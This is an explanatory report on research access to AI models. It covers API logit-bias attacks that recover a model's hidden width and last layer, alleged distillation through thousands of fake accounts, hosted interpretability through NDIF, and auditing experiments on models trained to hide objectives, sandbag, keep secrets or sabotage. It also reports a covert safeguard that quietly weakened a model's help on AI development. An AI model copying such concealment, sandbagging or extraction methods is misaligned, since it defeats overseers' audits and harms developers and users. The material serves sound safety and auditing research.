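These two features were enough to work out how the scores of hidden words compare with those of visible ones. Suppose the toy model's API shows only the top two words. On prompt A, word 4 leads with a score of 5, and an outsider wants to know the score of word 2. She adds 10 to word 2, which raises its score to 11 and puts it in the top two. The logarithms of the two words' probabilities now differ by 6 in favour of word 2. She subtracts the 10 she added and finds that word 2 originally scored 4 less than word 4. With five visible words, each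 request could compare four new words with a fixed one.

### What the attack recovered

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
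| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers did not try to recover the last layer of the three newer models because they wanted to protect the weights. They deleted the data from the attack and, at OpenAI's request, withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. Those widths were hard to keep secret because *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) had independently reported the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096.

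The attack recovered only a small part of each model. In the smallest LLaMA, a last layer of 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns would hold about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because those layers include nonlinear operations. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer, though it might help with other attacks.

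Khilar argues that the obstacle is a lack of information in the outputs, which a cleverer method would not overcome. In a toy model, Khilar could alter 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the last layer without changing any output, because the model's inputs never exercised those weights. Inputs to a real model are far more varied, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models to future work.

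### The price of closing the gap

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google introduced defences like those the paper suggests. A host can remove the logit bias, forbid customers to combine it with probabilities, or add random noise to the scores. Each option limits legitimate users too, since some researchers had used the logit bias to imitate fine-tuning, and noise makes every measurement less accurate.

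Hiding the probabilities is a poor defence by itself. Carlini and colleagues could still recover the scores by adjusting the bias setting until a different word ranked first, although using the probabilities as well made the attack about ten times cheaper. All their attacks needed the bias setting, so a host that removes it can keep showing the probabilities of the most likely words. They warn that other settings might also leak scores.

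Probabilities help safety evaluators because they reduce the variance of test results, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 100 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, but could read its probability from a single request if the API displayed it. Finlayson and colleagues also found that full outputs help outsiders check whether a host has changed a model and identify which model produced a given output. Hiding the probabilities from everyone therefore protects a small part of the weights but makes the host harder to check. Hiding them from anonymous customers and showing them to approved evaluators would make more sense.

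Even a few scores can reveal more than a host intends. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 scores could be enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that nobody had asked the model about. These details concern the input, not the weights, so exposing them matters little to a researcher who wrote the whole input, but it could matter if the host had added confidential instructions.

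### Copying behaviour instead of weights

Distillation can transfer some of a model's skills without access to its weights. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model, with different weights, to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading closed-model companies forbid customers to do it, according to Liu (2026) in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*.

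On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking this rule. It alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions |
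| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools, and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating software tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for only about 1% of the total. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would teach another model how to reach an answer as well as what to say. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

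Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got around this by using resellers who run large networks of fake accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

### What remains unverified

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, at most a few days later. After further American accusations in September, China's Commerce Ministry said claims of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis", according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's new allegations.

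Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it.

The number of exchanges also does not show how much they helped. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Testing that would require comparing a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them. Anthropic also used the accusation to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported.

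The evidence that distillation happens is stronger than the evidence that it explains the three companies' success. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from universities to industry. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes one example, in which researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. But the Straits Times adds that distillation is not illegal in itself and cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and designs.

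Later accusations have met the same doubts. In July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). OpenAI made its own allegation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A second accuser makes the claim more credible, but OpenAI competes with Moonshot.

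### Three different losses

People sometimes call parameter recovery, distillation and the theft of weight files "stealing a model", but they need different defences.

| Loss | What the other party gets | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering parameters through an API | Part of the weights; so far one layer, in disguised form | Limits on scores, bias and activations |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Finding and closing accounts, which does not recall the answers |
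| Theft of the weight files | The whole model, to run and change in private | Security on the machines that hold the files |

Stealing the weight files is the worst of these for safety, because the thief can do everything people did with the leaked LLaMA files. Limiting what an API returns does not stop someone from breaking into the storage.

Distillation is the loss companies report most often. It can also produce a model without the original's safety training or external safeguards. Anthropic says copied models are "unlikely" to keep such protections, which is plausible, though the copier could add its own safety training.

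### What this means for deeper research access

Activations would expose far more of the weights than probabilities do. In the five-word model, suppose the host also reveals that h was (2, 1) on prompt A and (1, 3) on prompt B. The outsider can then solve for all the weights exactly, as with the toy layer in the first section. For word 1, 2a + b = 2 and a + 3b = 1, so its row of weights (a, b) is (1, 0). Solving for a layer of width 4,096 would take about 4,096 suitable prompts. If an interface returned the activations on both sides of every multiplication, a patient user could work through the lower layers in the same way, including those that Carlini and colleagues could not reach.

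Carlini and colleagues cite work by Milli and colleagues (2019) showing that gradients are also enough to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly. Nobody had extended such attacks to commercial language models by 2024. For distillation, though, the most useful output is ordinary text, especially written reasoning, and every customer already receives text.

Rate limits work badly against people with many accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports a later allegation that operators linked to Alibaba made 151 million exchanges between May and July through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 470 a day for each account. A limit of 100 a day would have forced them to use about 16,400 accounts, fewer than Anthropic described in a single network in February. A limit would not have stopped the Shanghai researchers either, because they needed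 only about 5,000 answers. Counting requests across all users might catch an attack split across accounts, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this creates privacy risks.

Logging helps a host find a campaign and close its accounts. Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But one sign Anthropic looks for is thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and safety tests often involve such prompts too.

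Vetting helps a host tell honest applicants from fraudulent ones, though it puts some extra burden on the honest ones. Anthropic says that fraudsters most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and startups, so it tightened verification for all three.

These controls should work better for a small research programme than for a public API. A host can give each approved person one account, count the activations a whole team receives, and ask researchers about their unusual requests. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, access only to what a task requires, records of each operation and confidentiality agreements. They judge that such measures can probably keep the risks manageable. The measures would not stop a determined insider from keeping whatever the interface returned. For the most sensitive experiments, the host could run the researcher's analysis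 itself, as Shevlane proposed, and return only a summary, such as a classifier's accuracy.

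## Hosted access to a model's internals: the National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers can already send an analysis of an open-weight model to a host and get back the results, as Shevlane proposed. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free American service that runs large models on its own computers and lets researchers read and alter the models' activations over the internet. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a software library from the team at Northeastern University that also built NDIF.

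*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 184 papers on the internal workings of models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied weak models, which scored below 40% on MMLU, although much better open-weight models were available. Large models are expensive and awkward to run. One with 530 billion weights, for example, needs about a terabyte of graphics memory. Some researchers probably also chose small models because they are easier to understand, and free access to larger ones would not change that.

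### One experiment, step by step

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example using the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion weights, and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher makes three neurons, which are single numbers among the model's activations, much more active than usual. The model then produces a word such as "lie" instead of "truth".

The researcher first loads an outline of the model on her own computer. The outline lists the layers but contains no weights. She picks a point in layer 16 and writes a line of code that sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last word of the prompt. If she also wants to know how active they were before the change, she adds an earlier line that saves their values.

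Before running anything, NNsight turns her code into an "intervention graph", a list of operations that also records where each one connects to the model's own calculation. A connection can copy a value out of the model or put one in. In her code, one connection copies out the three original activations and another replaces them with 10.

NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. The server runs the prompt through the model up to the chosen point, copies the three activations, overwrites them and runs the remaining layers. It sends back only what the researcher marked for saving, here the three original activations and the model's scores for the next word. Her computer then looks up the word with the highest score.

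Within a single run, an experiment cannot use a value to change something that the value depends on. For example, the researcher could not use the final scores to adjust layer 16. She would have to save the scores and start a second run.

Most other experiments on internals follow the same pattern. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another to see whether the model's answer changes. Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send the activations to the researcher's machine, which alters them and sends them back. NDIF alters them on the server. It was significantly faster than Petals at patching, though the two systems were about equally fast at ordinary requests. NDIF can also calculate a result on the server, such as the difference between two words' scores, and return only that number.

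The changes last for a single run and do not alter the stored model, so many people can share one copy without disturbing each other's work. NNsight can also compute gradients and run training loops. In a test on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights, patching through NDIF was faster than patching on the researchers' own cluster for models with 3 billion weights or more.

### What NDIF offers in 2026

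The U.S. National Science Foundation funds NDIF, and a computing centre at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign supplies the processors. NDIF describes its users as researchers and students, and it works with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. Registration is free. The guide for new users mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and links to a status page for the full list. Both are much less capable than GLM-5.3 and the other leading open-weight models of 2026.

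NDIF is available now, according to its website. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 review of the national programme that provides some of NDIF's computing, still uses the future tense to describe what researchers will learn from NDIF.

NDIF has presented itself as a balance between closed models, which concentrate power in a few companies, and open models, which leave nobody accountable for the damage they do. Researchers can experiment on a hosted model without having its weights. However, anyone can get the weights of the models NDIF hosts from their developers, so this arrangement makes little difference to safety. Someone banned from NDIF for switching off a Llama model's refusals could download the model and do the same thing on their own hardware.

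NDIF solves the shortage of hardware. A university group that could not afford the processors for Llama 3.1 405B could study it through NDIF, which ran a pilot programme for that model. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. The developers keep those models secret, so more processors would not provide access.

### Which research needs the weights

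The secrecy of closed models would matter less if most useful research needed only a model's answers. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how researchers use weights when they have them. It reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight open-weight model families and found 258 that used the models in ways that required the weights (242 after removing duplicates). The table gives the share of the 258 papers that used the weights in each way, and many papers used them in more than one.

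| Use of the model | Share of papers | Possible through closed models' APIs? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining internals | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compressing the model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continuing the pretraining on large amounts of new text | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |

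The eighth use was prompting, which does not require access to the weights. Miller and colleagues also found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3. All of them prompted the models, and none fine-tuned them. A separate search for papers that fine-tuned closed models found eight, all using versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

These figures don't show how much of all research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted open-weight models. They also counted every kind of research, including work on making models cheaper or better at chemistry, so we can infer little about safety research from the shares.

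Bucknall and Trager (2023) looked only at safety research in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, classifying 66 papers and interviewing 12 researchers. Among the papers that were not about testing models' abilities or safety, 20 studied only models with public weights and one studied only models behind an API.

None of the 25 papers on models' internal workings relied on an API alone. Papers that tested models' abilities or safety used APIs more often, since much of that work only requires asking a model questions and reading its answers.

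Seven of the interviewees, all academics, told Bucknall and Trager that access often determined which projects they took on. One gave the example of "variable binding", in which a user tells the model that *x* stands for a certain word and then keeps using *x*. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open-weight models of the time struggled. Researchers could therefore examine the internals only of models that barely had the ability.

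Open-weight models have become much more capable since 2023, so this problem is smaller now, but it remains for questions about a particular closed model. For example, an experiment on Llama can suggest how Claude's refusals work, but confirming it requires an experiment on Claude.

CSET's table describes what companies allowed, which is less than what a host could allow. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for example, showed customers a few measures of training progress and nothing inside the model. Miller and colleagues accept that developers could in theory offer far more through an API, but say that worries about intellectual property, competition and revenue discourage them. NNsight already lets researchers examine and alter models, and do some training, on a host's machines. But testing a model on a phone requires putting the weights on the phone. A host could run a researcher's compression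 method for her, but the smaller model would have to stay on the host's computers, which would defeat much of the purpose of compressing it.

### Doing the same for a closed model

Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a "research API" for approved outsiders. It would show the scores behind a model's answers, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available, and offer related models that differ in size or training. It would also tell researchers more about how the developer trained each model. But it would not let them read or alter activations or weights, because Bucknall and Trager considered these too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature.

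The second reason is weaker now. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4o's activations to find the features behind emergent misalignment, and outsiders could not check the result on the same model. The first reason still applies, since someone with enough activations can work out the weights.

The basic technology for hosted access already exists. By 2021 Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon, which let researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt NDIF's approach and still keep their weights secret, though the companies would have to restrict the approach considerably.

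The outline that NNsight users load would reveal the number and size of a model's layers. Companies guard this information, as OpenAI did with the widths of its GPT-3.5 models. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that researchers could map where a model processes something without seeing the actual numbers. Another replied that any such arrangement would still reveal a lot about the model's structure. OpenMined, an organisation that works on privacy technology, has suggested letting auditors write code using a mock system and having the developer run that code on the real one. This would hide the weights, but the mock system has to resemble the real one closely enough for the code to work.

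The host of a closed model would also have to limit what it returns to users. NDIF aims to let people run any experiment they could run on their own hardware, and on a closed model that freedom would expose the weights. The intervention graph makes limiting the output easier because the host receives the whole list of operations before it runs any of them, and can reject a request that would return too much. Garçon runs whatever code the user writes, which is harder to check.

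Returning only one number per run would make copying very slow, because a thief extracting one weight at a time would need 8 billion runs to copy a model with 8 billion weights. This limit would suit a researcher testing whether one feature controls refusal, but not one who still has to find the relevant feature, as OpenAI's team did when it studied emergent misalignment. A host could let trusted researchers see more, or run the search on its own machines and return only the most promising candidates.

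### Secure enclaves and other protections

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) consider how to protect a model while outsiders run such tests remotely. They adopt Casper and colleagues' idea of "de facto white-box" access, which gives evaluators full use of a model without a copy of it. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but consider this impractical as a general rule without an international body to oversee it. Some evaluators have since begun working on site at Anthropic and OpenAI.

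The threats they list range from an evaluator who stores a password carelessly to a government that breaks in to steal the weights. Limits on what the interface returns would do little against either, because an intruder might bypass the interface.

Tlaie and Farrell's preferred technical protection for the model is a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a computer where code and data stay hidden even from the machine's operator. A developer could put its model in an enclave on a university's or regulator's computers, and the operators could test the model without being able to read its weights. If the model stayed with the developer, an enclave could instead hide the evaluator's test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass.

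In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights, and they gave no estimate of the cost. Bucknall and Trager had warned that strong security would make a service less efficient, and for that reason suggested running the research API separately from the commercial one. The developer would then have to set aside processors it could otherwise use to earn money.

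An enclave does not restrict the results that leave it, so the host would still need to limit them. Differential privacy adds random noise to results, which can make it harder to infer individual training examples from them but also makes the measurements less precise.

Other tools are further from practical use. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for large language models. A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer prove that its model had passed a test without revealing the model, but Tlaie and Farrell were unsure whether this would work at the scale of the leading models. The proof would also only confirm the result of a test that somebody had already designed, and a researcher exploring a model needs more than that.

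None of these tools determines who gets access. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could judge each application, and that more trusted researchers could have deeper access. They admit it would be difficult to agree on who counts as trusted, or even what counts as research.

### When the host withdraws or changes the model

A host can end access at any time. In April 2026 Anthropic closed an unauthorised route to Claude Mythos Preview, whereas Meta could not end access to LLaMA once it was on a torrent. But a host's power to end access also affects people who have done nothing wrong.

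Hosts of open-weight models also have to retire some models to make room for new ones. Jetstream's inference service, which runs open-weight models for researchers, offered Llama 3.3 70B from December 2024 to May 2025 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025 to May 2026, according to its *Inference Service Overview*. A doctoral student could easily lose a model halfway through a project. If the weights are open, she can find another host or run the model on a rented machine, but nobody else can supply a closed model that its developer has retired.

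Hosts also change the terms of access. While Miller and colleagues were working on their study, OpenAI updated its fine-tuning service twice, and the second update cut the training data a customer could upload from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes. Bucknall and Trager's proposed research API would keep old model versions available so that others could repeat an experiment, but a company would have to pay for computers to run models that few customers still want.

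A secret change to a model is worse for research than an announced one, because the researcher keeps working and gets misleading results. A safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had this problem. It made the model less effective at helping users develop advanced language models, including tasks such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips, and Anthropic did not plan to tell users when the safeguard was active. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from the system card.

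Anthropic said it acted because recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. According to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the company could apply the safeguard by changing the user's prompt, adding steering vectors, or using a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

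That is a tiny share of Anthropic's business, but it could include much of a researcher's work on whether AI can improve itself. If she had asked Fable 5 to build a pretraining system to see how much it could speed up AI development, the safeguard might have weakened the model's work, and she would have reported that the model was less capable than it was.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" and that the company had backed down within about a day of the first complaints. In a statement to WIRED, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to remove the safeguard, which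 it did not promise to do.

Secrecy presumably made the safeguards harder to evade, since a customer who sees that he has triggered one can reword his request. But a visible safeguard lets an honest researcher discard the affected answers or ask for an exemption. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* similarly called the model's visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and objected to the hidden measures.

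An outsider would find this kind of change hard to detect. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its files, to confirm that nobody has swapped the model for another. But a changed prompt, a steering vector or fine-tuning with LoRA can leave the original weight files unchanged, so their fingerprint would still match. The check would have to cover everything the host runs between the researcher's request and the model's answer.

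Someone who suspects that NDIF has altered a Llama model can run the same prompt on a downloaded copy and compare the activations. If the model were closed, the developer would have to let an independent party make the comparison.

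## An auditing experiment: what inspectors found with and without the internals

Access to a model's internals is worth protecting and paying for only if it helps inspectors find things they would otherwise miss. Researchers at Anthropic tested this by hiding an objective in a model and asking four teams to find it (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

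### The planted objective

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a separate program that scores its answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this. They gave it invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just a few odd habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

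The four teams had three days to identify the model's objective. Three teams could use the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests through an API, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to trick the model into revealing the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features.

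The three successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the internals made the difference. A search of the data could turn up the invented documents, which described the reward models' errors outright, and features inside the model could suggest what to search for. To find out how a team would have done with only the weights or only the data, Marks and colleagues would have needed at least two more kinds of team.

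Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The teams may have differed in skill.

The planted objective was probably easier to trace than one that arose naturally. A model might learn to exploit a reward model's errors simply because training rewarded it for doing so, and then no document would describe those errors. The experiment used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often inspectors would wrongly report one in a harmless model.

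### The same inspector with different tools

People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic gave agents the challenge it had set the human teams. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a different agent, which only talked to the models it tested, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an agent to compare tools on a much larger set of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents that described it and others on sample conversations that showed it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for some and a stronger one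 for others, which gave 56 models.

The inspector was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and most set-ups gave it one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The same agent investigated each model 16 times with each set-up, so, unlike with the human teams, differences between inspectors could not explain the results.

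Three of the tools change how the inspector questions the model. With prefilling, the inspector writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. With user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message, which can reveal things it has learned to hide only when speaking as the assistant. With text completion, the model continues a passage outside any conversation. The agent often used these tools badly or not at all, so Sheshadri and colleagues also built "scaffolded" versions, in which another model writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers.

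| What the agent had besides chat | Kind of access | Success across all models |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

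The five tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Averaged across all four groups, the tools had nearly no effect.

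Honesty steering accounts for much of this poor result. Steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. The other four tools average about three points above chat alone, still far below the scaffolded black-box tools.

The internals did help with some behaviours. One group of models argued against AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one such model, the agent found this in one of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the behaviour in eight runs, because it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government and knew what to ask about. With an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But without the internals, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each reached 15.

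The best results also bear on how much the training data contributed, a question that Marks and colleagues' experiment left open. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. This is probably because a model trained on documents tends to write similar ones when asked to continue a text, so the inspector recovers some of the training data. Something similar happened with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the white-box tools exposed this favouritism. When the agent had these models write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

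### How far these results carry

AuditBench may underestimate what a good inspector could do with a model's internals. In models that faked solutions to programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent did not work out what these features meant and asked general questions about puzzles and code. An experienced researcher might have done better. Three of the white-box tools also took their activations from 50 general prompts, which may have missed behaviours that appear only in special circumstances.

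The planted behaviours may bias the comparison the other way. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves small, readable traces in a model's activations, which could make internals more useful here than for finding a fault that developed gradually. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where their white-box tools worked unrealistically well on one kind of model until the team added unrelated conversations to its training data.

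Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a secret without admitting it. One gave hints about a secret word, another obeyed coded instructions, and the third answered as though it knew the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret. When the only answers it could see were ordinary ones, adding information from the trained model's internals usually improved its guesses. The same information taken from a model without the secret mostly did not help, so the tools were detecting real traces of the secret.

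Black-box methods worked better on direct questions about the secret. With prefilling and user persona sampling, the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time on coded instructions and gender, more often than with any tool that read the internals. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret internally, which leaves little to find in its activations. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

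These methods count as black-box because they use only text, but ordinary customers cannot always use them. Cywiński and colleagues call completing a half-written user message a "non-standard" form of access. A host could offer it to approved inspectors without showing them activations, which would avoid the risk that they work out the weights. In these experiments, this form of access would have helped more than access to the internals.

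### Models that hide an ability

Inspectors face a different problem with sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build such models and another try to catch them. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic.

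The builders made five models from Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the builders prove that these models still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the builders could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

The inspectors first had 160 person-hours, or four people working full-time for a week. They could question the models and read their activations, but not train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly, when calling every model honest would have got three right. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers.

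Questioning failed because the builders had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. Reading the activations worked better. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the double negatives caused false alarms, and the inspectors struggled to tell which signals to trust.

The inspectors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test, but training on a different test did not work. The single-example training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but honest models sometimes improved too, and the inspectors still got only two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues conclude that training is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it happened, and recommend that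 developers use it for removal. They also warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that sandbags for its own reasons.

Models that don't try to hide are much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their aims, so the result gives little reassurance about a model that does so.

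Anthropic's Samuel Marks is an author of all these auditing experiments, and several of them start from the same Llama model, so they don't independently confirm one another. AuditBench, the sandbagging study and the secrets study published their models, so outsiders can check those three.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

In 2024, before any of these experiments, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than black-box access. The later evidence supports some of their premises better than others.

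Casper and colleagues begin by noting that there are far too many possible inputs for an auditor to test. They are plainly right, so questioning a model can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there is none. Reading the internals could prove the absence of faults only if somebody understood them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this for large models. In AuditBench, the average success rate on the hardest group of models was 22.2%, and no tool, with or without access to the internals, beat chat by more than about two points. A clean audit of such a model would be weak evidence that it has no fault, whatever access the auditor had.

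Casper and colleagues also say that black-box results can mislead, because they depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass without fixing the fault. The sandbagging experiment supports this, since models that imitated a weaker one fooled people who were looking for that trick. But the internals also misled inspectors, because probes gave wrong results on double negatives and honesty steering produced false confessions. An inspector with white-box access gets more evidence, but some of it is wrong, and it can be harder to check than an answer in plain English.

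The central premise is that white-box access makes stronger tools possible. Casper and colleagues mean three kinds: using gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, interpreting its internals, and fine-tuning it.

The auditing experiments hardly tested gradient searches. Casper and colleagues make a good case for these searches, which find strings of apparent nonsense that no person would think to try. However, they also report that gradient searches on open-weight models produced several of the best attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor without access to a model's gradients can therefore get some of the benefit by searching on another model, though probably not all of it.

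Interpretation has the weakest support. It helped with some models, did nothing for others and sometimes made the inspector perform worse. In AuditBench, asking better questions was usually more productive than looking inside the model, although Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. Interpretation could become more useful as the tools improve. The evidence for fine-tuning is much stronger, as the sandbagging experiment showed.

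Casper and colleagues also argue that auditors need "outside-the-box" information, including the training data, because it helps them choose what to test and trace a fault to its source. The teams with training data succeeded, which fits this argument, but they also had the weights. Such information may be the easiest form of deeper access to provide, since an auditor can search training data without using the model. A developer may still object, because its data is a trade secret and can contain private or copyrighted material.

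Casper and colleagues claim that developers can give auditors deeper access without an unacceptable risk of leaks, but none of the auditing experiments tested this. They accept that some requests could let an auditor reconstruct part of a model, so they want a procedure in which a developer can object to a request and somebody else decides. They also argue that auditors need not be a greater risk than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to recruit. That argument is reasonable for trade secrets but less so for the weight files, which a developer can keep from both auditors and most of its staff.

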